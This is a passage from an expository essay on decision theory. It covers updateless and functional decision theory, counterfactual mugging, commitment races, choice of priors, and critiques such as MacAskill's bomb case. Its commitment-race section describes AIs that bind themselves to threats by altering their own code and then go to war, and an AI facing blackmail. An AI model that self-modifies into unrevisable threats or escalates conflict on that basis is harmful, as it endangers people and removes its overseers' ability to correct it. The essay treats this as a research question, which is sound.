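If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 75%, so her expected payoff is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 25%, so her expected payoff is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. This example belongs to a family in which each player cooperates with probability x and has an expected payoff of 1 + x. The family ranges from mutual defection (x = 0) to mutual cooperation (x = 1). Spohn defines conditional probabilities for actions a player never takes by using a limit of distributions in which every action has a positive probability.

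In a dependency equilibrium, each player's choice seems to cause the other's. Spohn answers that the players' decision situations can have a common cause. The players can break that link and defect, or maintain it and cooperate. Unlike Hofstadter's argument, this account does not require a symmetric game. But any pair of actions that is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, so the account makes cooperation rationally possible without making it the only rational choice.

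*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) explains cooperation without assuming that the players reason alike. Its players are translucent, meaning each thinks the others may notice if she changes her plan. In one example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm r, and being sued costs it p. Each firm believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too. Neither sues if p × ε is greater than r. With a gain of $1 million and a penalty of $20 million, a leak probability above 5% is enough to deter both firms.

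Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the same idea to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. She expects the other player to cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she switches to defecting, the other player will detect it with probability α and defect too. Cooperating is worth βb − c and switching is worth (1 − α) × βb, so she cooperates when αβb is greater than c. If b is $10, c is $2 and β is 60%, α must be above one third. They concede that such beliefs are arguably inappropriate in an anonymous laboratory, and suggest that people bring them from everyday life.

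A leak is an ordinary effect of a decision, so even a causal agent would take it into account. Translucency therefore explains some real cooperation, but it gives a causal agent no reason to cooperate with a twin in a sealed room.

### When ignoring threats pays

An agent that is easy to predict is also easy to threaten. In the blackmail case described earlier, a researcher demands $100 million from an AI and threatens to do $150 million of damage. Suppose he predicts the AI's response with accuracy q, makes the threat only if he expects the AI to pay, and always carries it out if the AI refuses. An AI that always pays loses q × $100 million on average, and one that always refuses loses (1 − q) × $150 million. Refusing is better when q is above 60%. At 99% accuracy, the average loss is $99 million for paying and $1.5 million for refusing.

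If the researcher threatens every AI without making a forecast, refusing costs $150 million and paying costs $100 million. The policy of refusing is valuable only for preventing the threat. A blackmailer therefore has a reason to commit to his threat before he considers how the AI will respond. If the AI then takes his commitment as given, it pays. The AI has a similar reason to commit to refusing before it considers what he has done. If both make these commitments, he carries out the threat.

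### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that any agents who choose only by expected consequences can end up racing to commit first, because they threaten others who seem likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out her steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw theirs out without seeing the other do it, they crash. Who counts as first depends less on clock time than on what each agent has learned about the other when she commits.

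Updateless agents are especially vulnerable to this problem because adopting an updateless policy amounts to making many commitments at once. A real agent can't work out every consequence of a policy, so she has to decide how long to think before committing to it. More thought might improve the policy, but it might also reveal another agent's commitment, and she may then find it best to yield.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. The first uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of a resource, neither gets anything without a deal, and the first AI can't use more than 50. By the Nash solution, each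 should get 50. By the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the first should get 33⅓ and the second 66⅔. If each AI demands the share its own standard gives it, the demands add up to 116⅔, and each sees the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, they end up at war.

One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. A second objection is that a clever AI would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. He replies that the advantage of moving early pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough to do this. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, whereas Yudkowsky expects that superintelligent agents would very probably avoid it.

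Players who can read each other's code still have a conflict to settle. Halpern and Pass report that suitable programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself. The players must still agree on one of these outcomes, and each prefers a different one.

An agent can simply avoid simulating the other side until she has made her own commitment, so that the other side's commitments can't influence her. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on this idea. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from causing a disaster.

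An agent can also limit the damage by refusing only some of the time. Suppose the AI that considers 50 units fair faces a demand for 66⅔. If it accepts with a probability just below 75%, the other side expects slightly less than 50 and gains nothing by asking for more. But if the other side sincerely considers 66⅔ fair and keeps demanding it, the two still fight about a quarter of the time.

Another option is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each agent can confirm or withdraw it in light of what the others have decided. This would catch some accidental clashes, but the agents could start a new race over the final decisions, and they would all have to adopt the procedure before making any binding commitments. An agent could also adopt a decision theory under which it rewards others for visibly doing their part in a joint plan that is good for everyone. However,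 the agents may disagree about which plan that is, and each must be willing to study the others before committing, which an agent has reason to avoid if it expects to lose bargaining power by doing so.

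## Which beliefs an updateless agent should start from

An agent who commits before studying the others has to rely on what she believes at that point. An updateless agent is always in this position, because she judges every policy by her prior, however much she has learned since. Two such agents with the same desires and evidence may therefore act differently if they started from different priors.

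### How the prior settles whether to pay

In counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays on heads loses $100 there and gains $10,000 on tails. Earlier the coin was fair. Suppose instead that her prior gives heads a probability of h. Compared with refusing, paying is worth:

- (1 − h) × $10,000 − h × $100 = $10,000 − h × $10,100

She pays if h is below 10,000/10,100, or about 99.01%.

| Prior chance of heads | Average gain from paying |
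|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 90% | $910 |
| 99% | $1 |
| 99.5% | −$49.50 |

The cutoff is the reward divided by the sum of the reward and the payment, so a reward of only $1,000 would lower it to about 90.9%. The agent knows in every row that the coin landed heads, so the rows differ only in her prior.

Puzzles usually include a prior, such as that the coin is fair, but real situations don't. Causal and evidential agents can choose using only their current beliefs. An updateless agent also needs the beliefs she started from, and her theory doesn't specify what they should have been. Demski considers this a real drawback of the theory, though a small one for an agent who learns by Bayesian updating and so already has a prior.

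However, a prior that is good for learning may be bad for planning. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that an agent who has to learn what kind of world she is in needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange possibilities. One of these might be Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. Demski gives it a probability of 50%, but 1% is enough if the lizards pay $1,000,000. Under that prior, paying the predictor on Earth is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, while refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. So the agent refuses, even though she can see that she is on Earth. The usual claim that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging therefore holds only if nothing else in the prior outweighs the predictor's offer.

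### When the coin is a digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, he gives $10,000 to an agent who would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so he asks for the money. An agent who has not computed the digit may give each possibility a probability of 50%, which makes the expected payoffs the same as for a fair coin. Unlike the result of a coin toss, however, the digit could not have been different.

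A post by cousin_it, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), argues for paying even after computing the digit. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face this problem with the millionth digit. The AI can't compute that digit yet, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program pays amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers the two equally likely, so it accepts the bet and writes a program that pays even when the program has a proof that the digit is even.

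An AI that never wants to replace itself with a different program must already behave like this one. It needs a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements, and it must keep paying even if the parity of the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. cousin_it found this conclusion startling and asked whether there was a way to avoid it.

One possible response is to deny that the problem is well-defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done had it been even. But an agent who checked the digit would find that it was odd. Nesov proposed that the predictor edit her program, replacing the step that computes the digit's parity with the answer "even", and then run the rest. Dai objected that the result depends on how the predictor edits the program, and asked what the agent would do if 1 were even. By contrast, there is a definite answer to what she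 would do if someone merely told her the digit was even, because the predictor can run her program on that message.

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor, shows that an agent's reward can depend on how the predictor edits her program. Suppose the digit is odd, and two agents each plan to pay only if their own calculations show that it is odd, since a request for money would then mean they were in the predictor's simulation. The predictor's edit changes every calculation in the first agent but misses some in the second. In the simulation, the first concludes that the digit is even and refuses to pay, while the second still concludes that it is odd and pays. Only the second gets the reward, although both have the same plan. Diffractor infers that such problems are about controlling the predictor's calculation and give no reason to care about mathematically impossible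 worlds. This is a good objection when the predictor edits the agent's program, but it doesn't affect cousin_it's argument when the predictor only runs the agent on a message she will not check.

### Planning before doing the mathematics

A logically updateless agent evaluates policies as if she had not yet learned certain mathematical facts. Standard versions of updateless decision theory avoid the need for this by assuming that the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only from observation, so she can plan every response in advance.

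In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant explains why this doesn't work when the agent also learns mathematics. When she makes the plan, she knows less mathematics than the later self who carries it out, and she has too little computing power to list a response to every theorem she might prove. So she has to hand control to a more capable program that she doesn't fully understand. Garrabrant compares this to a person trying to direct a more powerful AI.

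Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a compromise that uses logical induction, the method described earlier for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. The agent runs it briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy for how to use the results of a longer run. This handles several of the standard problems, but Demski did not expect it to bring the insight that a real solution would. It also leaves open how long the first run should be. If the run is too short, the agent chooses her policy using poor probabilities, but if it is long enough to settle the parity of the digit, she has already updated on it and has no reason to pay.

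Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that this dilemma is unavoidable in general. Knowing a fact helps an agent in some situations, but letting her actions depend on it hurts her in others. She can't avoid the dilemma by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, she has updated, and if it doesn't, she might as well have made it beforehand. She could get both benefits if she knew exactly which situations were coming, but real agents rarely know so much about their future. With that knowledge, she could, for example, plan to compute the digit only if a quiz-show host asked for it, and to forget it straight afterwards.

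Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because she responds to it as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed but argued that the earlier self still has to decide which information her actions should depend on, and may decide badly. If two players of Chicken both start out expecting most opponents to swerve, they may both follow the policy that looks best in advance and crash.

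Updatelessness therefore resolves conflicts between an agent and her earlier self, but not conflicts between agents. Soto thinks most superintelligent AIs are unlikely to settle on the same degree of updatelessness or to avoid commitment races easily. But Soto acknowledges that they may find most kinds of thinking safe, so the argument doesn't show that they will fail.

Soto also describes a range of partly updateless theories, which update on some facts but not others. One reader suggested that an agent should update on her own computations but not on her observations. She would pay when the predictor used a coin and refuse when he used a digit she had computed. She would have no reason to avoid thinking, but she would give up the average gain from the digit version. Soto objected that other agents might still exploit her willingness to learn.

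Diffractor suggests that an agent does better by updating on whatever the predictor holds fixed when he imagines a different outcome. Suppose a first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, the predictor asks for $1. If it is 1, he gives $2 to an agent who would have paid. An agent who always pays averages 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. An agent who looks at the first bit and is willing to pay only if it is 1 averages 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. Looking helps because the predictor keeps the first bit fixed when he imagines a different second bit. If he changed both, she would do better to choose her policy before looking. The rule is useful only if she knows how he imagines the alternatives.

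### Replacing a prior that left something out

A prior can also omit a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who foresees her policy and responds in his own interest. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. He swerves if her policy is to drive on whatever he does, which gives her 0, but he drives on if her policy is to swerve when he drives on, which gives her −1.

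Now suppose there is a probability c that he is crazy and will drive on regardless. A policy of always driving on is then worth −10c, and a policy of swerving when he drives on is worth −1. Swerving is better if c is above 10%.

If this possibility never occurred to Alice, she plans to drive on. She then sees the other car coming straight at her, which she had thought impossible, and realises that the driver may be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to her plan. An open-minded one asks what prior she should have had if she had known of the possibility from the start, and follows the best policy under that prior. If she would have given the crazy driver a probability of 50%, always driving on is worth −5, so she swerves. She reaches this decision by replacing the prior by which she judges policies, rather than by conditioning on seeing the other car drive on.

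A sane predictor can exploit this. If he foresees that driving on will make Alice think of the crazy driver and swerve, he drives on, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that in some problems no policy is both ex ante optimal by the new prior and safe from such exploitation. They would keep ex ante optimality and accept the risk. Alice also needs a way to choose the new prior. One popular rule keeps the ratios between her old probabilities unchanged, but critics object that becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

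Demski would let the agent's prior change even when she has thought of every possibility. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Under the original prior, each week's deal is worth $4,950 on average, so the agent never stops paying. After two years she has paid $10,400 for an outcome she has known all along did not happen. Demski considers requiring her to take every fact into account eventually. She would then at some point stop paying and stop obeying the lizards, but she would no longer be dynamically consistent, since at the start she would have paid to bind herself to continue.

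Demski doesn't endorse this requirement outright, but argues that people have a reason to want something like it because they are unsure which prior is really theirs. Suppose the designers of an AI have narrowed their prior to two candidates, and acting on a mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct one. They would want the AI to find out which was correct and use it.

A defender of the fixed prior can answer that any updating gives an agent a reason to rewrite herself to stop updating. When Demski wrote the post, he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would keep their own theory. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory in *Understanding Trust* (2025). These results strengthen the case for consistency, but they don't determine which prior an agent should be consistent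 with.

### Bargaining between possible worlds

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) develops the idea that an agent's hypotheses should bargain with one another. In its main example, an AI thinks it equally likely that people value rainbows or puppies, and will soon be able to tell which. A universe filled with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and one filled with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

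If people care only about their own universe, the best policy is to make whatever they turn out to want, which is worth 95 on average. But suppose they also care, just as much, about what the AI would have made in the universe where the other hypothesis was true:

| The AI's policy | Value if people want rainbows | Value if people want puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
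| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless AI always makes rainbows, even after learning that people want puppies. If its prior had given rainbows a probability below 9/19 (about 47.4%), it would always make puppies. A small change in the prior reverses the policy, and under either policy one group of people gets nothing.

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation:

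1. Take as the fallback the policy that an updating agent would follow.
2. For each hypothesis, work out how much better a proposed policy would be than the fallback if that hypothesis were true.
3. Among the policies that make no hypothesis worse off than the fallback, choose the one with the largest product of these gains.

This is the Nash bargaining solution, applied to hypotheses instead of people. In the example, any gain for one hypothesis is a loss for the other, so the AI can't improve on the fallback, and it makes whatever people turn out to want. Trade would become possible if, for instance, each universe were twice as good for making what its own people don't want. The AI could then make puppies in the rainbow-lovers' universe and rainbows in the puppy-lovers' universe, which would be worth 200 to the rainbow-lovers and 180 to the puppy-lovers. Those are gains of 100 and 90 over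 the fallback, and no other policy gives a larger product.

One reader objected that if people care equally about both universes, always making rainbows is correct because rainbows are worth more. Demski replied that people who are unsure of their values want to satisfy their true ones, whichever those are, and that the bargain is better by that standard. The bargain is never worse than updating. But rainbow-lovers would get only 100 from it, compared with 200 from the ordinary updateless AI, so the bargain protects the puppy-lovers by giving the rainbow-lovers less.

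Bargaining can also lead the agent to refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, where an updateless agent usually pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, she refuses because paying would leave her worse off under heads than the fallback of refusing. But if both results belong to one hypothesis, she pays because doing so gains $4,950 on average. The theory therefore replaces part of the question of which prior to use with the question of how to divide it into hypotheses. Demski suggests giving more weight to the gains of more probable hypotheses, which makes the division matter less.

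Another weakness is that two hypotheses may have exactly opposite values. No policy can then be better than the fallback under both, so the product is never above zero, and the AI has no reason to prefer a policy that would be better under every other hypothesis. Demski expects that an AI produced by machine learning would often consider such pairs, and would then need some other standard.

### Caring less about worlds one has ruled out

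An agent could also keep her prior but care less about worlds once she has ruled them out. Let w be the weight she gives to gains in such a world, where w is 0 if she updates fully and 1 if she is fully updateless. After a fair coin lands heads, she pays the $100 if w × $10,000 is more than $100, which means w must be above 1%. If the reward were only $101, w would have to exceed 99%. With a weight of 50%, she would pay in the first case and refuse in the second. This approach leaves her to choose w, and it gives up dynamic consistency when the gain is small, since before the toss she would have accepted the $101 deal, which is worth $0.50 on average.

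Reduced concern of this kind may suit people better than full updatelessness. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai notes that people seem to have indexical values, which depend on who and where they are. Someone about to be copied may want the copies to share some money, but afterwards each copy may want all of it. Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by assuming the agent has no such values. Dai also pointed out that the theory turns the question of how likely one is to be a particular observer into one of preference, without explaining where the preference comes from. People also can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should work out which other choices are correlated with theirs.

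Dai was no longer sure that the theory was on the right track. It had seemed to solve several problems at once, but had revealed others few people had considered, including how to be logically updateless. One commenter replied that the choice of prior is subjective, because agents with a given prior tend to do well in the kinds of universe to which it gives more weight, and no prior is best in all universes. Dai said that a subjective or arbitrary choice would be unsatisfying.

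Even a well-chosen prior may not give a causal agent a reason to become updateless. Dai imagined a population of mostly updateless or timeless agents and a few causal agents whom nobody can identify. The agents are paired to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose 90% are updateless and cooperate, 10% are causal and defect, and the payoffs are Hofstadter's. A cooperator averages 0.9 × $3 = $2.70, while a causal agent averages 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $1 = $4.60. One reply to Dai was that anyone does well if others wrongly believe that their choices are correlated with hers, much as a cheat does well if nobody suspects her. That explains the causal agents' advantage but doesn't give them a reason to become updateless.

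## Whether average winnings are the right test of a decision theory

The causal agents in Dai's mixed population earn more than the cooperators they exploit. Yet defenders of functional decision theory usually appeal to winnings, because one-boxers end up far richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such comparisons the main reason to accept their theory. They argue that anyone would be pleased to hear that their daughter followed it, since she would get more of what she wanted. They add that it would be strange if parents had to hide books about the correct theory of rationality from their children.

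### When a problem is fair

Causal theorists such as Joyce reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, so the fact that two-boxers end up with less money doesn't show that they made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that agents can be rewarded for following a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever action comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor paid only people who followed this rule, they would get rich, but nobody would conclude that the rule was rational.

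But the alphabetical predictor pays people for how they reach a decision, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays for the decision she expects, whatever reasoning leads to it. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees that Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxing and not irrationality as such. He thinks causal theorists should simply accept that rational people end up poorer.

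Fairness is hard to define precisely. Suppose someone copies a functional agent and fines anyone who presses the same button as the copy. The fine depends only on which button the player presses, yet a functional agent always pays it and a causal agent may not. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare the functional agent with a causal agent who is fined for pressing the same button as a copy of himself, but they have no general method for translating a problem from one theory to another.

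The definition also relies on a disputed idea of what depends on the agent. As *On Functional Decision Theory* points out, a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome depends on the contents of box B, which the agent can't control. An evidential theorist can count every correlation as dependence, and evidential agents then often do better than others.

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a reversed case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the reversed case, but people who would one-box in the original get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. If the demon never errs, being disposed to one-box in the original pays only if the agent is at least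 slightly more likely to face the original than the reversal.

Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition because it rewards behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between it and Newcomb's Problem, since the demon in each favours people with a certain disposition. One reader replied that people often decide whether to trust someone by predicting what she will do, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This is a good reason to expect trustworthy people to prosper, but it is about what the world is like, not what rationality requires. An updateless agent would adopt a policy of taking both boxes in both problems if her prior made Newcomb's Revenge more likely than Newcomb's Problem.

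### A box with a bomb in it

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that functional decision theory does badly by its own test. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put a bomb in the left box only if he predicted that she would take the right one. He errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. He left a note saying that he had predicted she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

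Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. A functional agent takes the left box, because if her algorithm's output were "left", the simulation would almost certainly have given the same output and there would be no bomb. Judged in advance, a policy of taking the right box costs $100, while a policy of taking the left box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. The second policy is better unless dying is worse for her than losing $10²⁶.

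MacAskill argues that this advice violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. He adds that someone who thinks we should never be completely certain can accept a similar principle for near-certainty.

Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's post that the error rate is part of the decision problem, so it is legitimate to judge the agent by the probabilities that rate implies. MacAskill had objected that this standard gives absurd results, since someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has learned that she prefers hummus should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy in advance is to eat whichever filling one turns out to like, so the updateless agent also chooses hummus. This answers the sandwich objection but gives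 no independent reason to prefer Demski's standard in the bomb case, where, unlike in the sandwich case, the two standards disagree.

Another reader noticed that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb, so the updateless agent survives. If the simulation saw a bomb too, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. A person who cares only about herself would still take the right box, because it saves her life if she is real and she loses nothing if she is simulated. Updateless decision theory assumes the agent has no such indexical values. The reader thought this might explain why the theory's advice seems wrong for humans, and that it mattered less for an AI, which need not be selfish.

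The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, answers that one can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is real. A reader on LessWrong replied that the agent and the simulation would then differ in a way that affects their choices, making the simulation a poor predictor. That reply is right only if knowing she is conscious changes what the agent does. An unconscious simulation might still make the same statements and the same choice.

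### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill also objects to the distinction between modelling an agent and reading signs. A functional agent takes both boxes if the predictor relies only on facts such as nationality, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. If a physical process both inclines people to one-box and fills the box, a functional agent treats it like the lesion. But if a person inspects the process and fills the box accordingly, the agent may have to treat that person as a predictor. If the process gradually becomes more like a reasoner, the theory's advice must change at some point, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

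The earlier formula for imperfect predictors removes part of this difficulty. If s is the chance that the predictor works out the agent's function, one-boxing is better by s × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Raising s from 0.09% to 0.11% reverses the advice, but it changes the comparison only from −$100 to +$100. A small change in s therefore reverses the advice only when the two options are worth nearly the same. Evidential decision theory has a similar threshold in the predictor's accuracy.

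This defence treats s as the probability of some fact, but MacAskill denies that there is such a fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" abroad, and different functions if it means "negative". He thinks that whether they compute the same function therefore depends on how people interpret the display. On many accounts of computation, a physical process also carries out many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to carry out the agent's algorithm, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice.

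A practical answer to the calculator example, from the LessWrong discussion, is that anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, so the change of notation doesn't matter. Likewise, an agent can suppose that her code returns "cooperate" and prove that a translated copy would cooperate too. This test relies on proof, not statistics, so it excludes the lesion. But it gives no answer for a human predictor whose thinking nobody can write down as code.

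### Whom to count

Schwarz asks what an agent should do if she can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody will ever learn what she did. He considers it insane to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case like the earlier threat to the AI. Once a blackmailer starts a program, it will publish facts that cost her victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000. Because the facts incriminate her too, she starts it only if she predicts payment. Suppose she always recognises people who would pay, but mistakes 0.09% of the others for payers:

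| | Chance of blackmail | Loss if blackmailed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim who would pay | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Victim who would refuse | 0.09% | $1,000,000 | $900 |

Those who pay do far better among people who have received the threat, but those who refuse do slightly better among everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison across everyone, in the last column, so their agent refuses, though she would pay if the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1%. In Schwarz's version, with a demand of $1, she would refuse only if the rate were below one in a million. A reader offered Schwarz this as a correction, but he replied that his objection needs only one case in which the blackmailer is that reliable.

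Another reader objected that a person who refuses would never receive a threat from a perfect predictor, so the case is impossible. Schwarz answered that all his predictors are fallible. He accepts that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is how well a theory does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He expects causal agents to win by that standard.

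His other main case is called Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would much rather exist than not. He thinks his father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Suppose a life without children is worth 100 to him, a life with them 80, and never existing 0. Let s be the chance that his father used the same function, and suppose the father would otherwise have had children. If the function's output is "have children", the son gets 80. If it is "don't", he gets (1 − s) × 100 on average. A functional agent therefore has children and is miserable if s is above 20%, while a causal agent in his position lives happily without them.

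One reply is that this comparison leaves out people who were never born. If causal agents had causal fathers who faced the same choice, those fathers would have had no children. A reader of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that agents who maximise average winnings would have children here. As in the blackmail case, Schwarz counts only those who face the decision, while his critics also count those whose policies kept them from facing it. Both counts are arithmetically correct, so winnings can't decide between the theories until someone justifies a way of counting.

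### Acts, dispositions and loyalty to a plan

MacAskill suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. Causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for acts. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure would serve an agent best over her life, and that the answer depends on what the world is like. If his daughter might carry a gene that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, he would hope she followed evidential decision theory, presumably because that would be good news about her genes. In practice, simple rules of thumb would serve her better than any of these theories, because nobody can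 do the calculations all day.

He proposes judging everything by its causal effects, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even when it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because others can tell what sort of person one is. Schwarz similarly distinguishes binding oneself from deciding. A person who bound herself in advance to take one box later does so, but Schwarz thinks she is then blindly carrying out a plan rather than making a rational decision.

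Schwarz also points out that an engineer could make agents cooperate by changing what they want. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. An agent who cares equally about both sentences counts a total of two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case, so staying silent is never worse for her, even by causal reasoning. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender is a poor target for blackmail. Such motives may well explain how real people cooperate, but giving them to an agent changes her goals instead of showing her how to pursue the goals she has.

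A related proposal treats updateless behaviour as loyalty to one's past self. The agent resolves once to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. She can admit that paying her rescuer after leaving the desert, or even taking the box with the bomb, is irrational as an isolated act, and still do it out of loyalty to the resolution. This avoids the claim that she changes the past. It also fits ordinary experience, since people sometimes get up early only because they resolved to the night before. But the resolution has no effect on a predictor who examined her before she made it, and it doesn't determine which correlations she should have counted when making it. A causal theorist can also ask why she may bind herself to this general rule if the problem gives her no way to bind herself to a particular act.

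### Putting a procedure into a problem

Demski rejects the compromise in which one theory is right about acts and another about policies. He distinguishes a decision-point, a set of beliefs with a list of available actions, from a decision problem. A decision procedure takes a decision-point and returns an action, while a decision problem takes a whole procedure and returns a history of what happened and how good it was. One finds out how well a procedure does by running it in the problem.

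The problem may call the procedure several times but can't depend on its code, which excludes predictors who pay people directly for their reasoning. It may still depend on what the procedure would do in some other situation, so Newcomb's Revenge is a legitimate problem.

Demski also wants problems to be calibrated, meaning that the beliefs given to the procedure match what happens when it runs. The smoking lesion fails this requirement for both causal and evidential agents, because if everyone chooses alike, smoking is not correlated with the lesion. A causal agent's beliefs about smokers are then false because of how she chooses, so her result doesn't count for or against her theory. By contrast, any procedure can be run in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and the procedures that one-box earn more.

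The meaning of calibration is open to dispute. To run the transparent problem, the predictor may have to consult the procedure about a full box that doesn't exist. A lenient definition allows this, and updateless agents do best on average under it, provided they have the right prior. A strict definition counts this as deceiving the imagined agent and requires that she be told she may be imaginary. Agents who update do better under the strict definition because they have the information they need. Demski leans towards the lenient definition because it seems to cover more problems, but he isn't sure that it does.

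His other argument doesn't rely on averages. An agent is a collection of parts that serve shared purposes, as a shark's skin and teeth do, so good advice should not set an agent's decisions against one another. The traveller who refuses to pay in town defeats the purpose she had in the desert. This argument gives a reason to care about the policy without assuming that policies are what one should measure. The argument is weaker if the agent is unsure what she values. She might care only about the real world and regard the result of a coin toss as part of what settles her values. Demski allows such an agent to refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

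On this approach, the bomb case needs an account of how agents come to face it. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, a procedure that takes the right box pays $100 in almost every run, and one that takes the left box meets the bomb once in a trillion trillion runs. MacAskill's agent can accept this and reply that she wants advice about the run she is in. Calibration is also a demanding condition, since real agents are often badly mistaken about their situation. Demski expects a more realistic theory to replace this condition with guarantees about what agents can learn.

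### Measuring success explicitly

Greene proposes that decision theorists work like experimenters, by specifying a problem, changing one variable, and recording the average result. In Newcomb's problem, if the variable is the act and the contents of the opaque box stay fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If the variable is the agent's theory, and she can adopt it before the prediction, a theory that recommends one-boxing earns far more. Greene prefers to test theories because he finds it odd to count a person's rationality among the obstacles to her success.

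The experiment needs some idealisation. Nozick's original story described only the agent's confidence in the predictor, which doesn't determine what one-boxers actually earn. Greene therefore stipulates that her probabilities match the real chances. He also removes limits on her thinking and excludes rewards for following a particular theory. Such rewards would ruin the comparison, just as poisoning only the patients who received the drug would ruin a drug trial.

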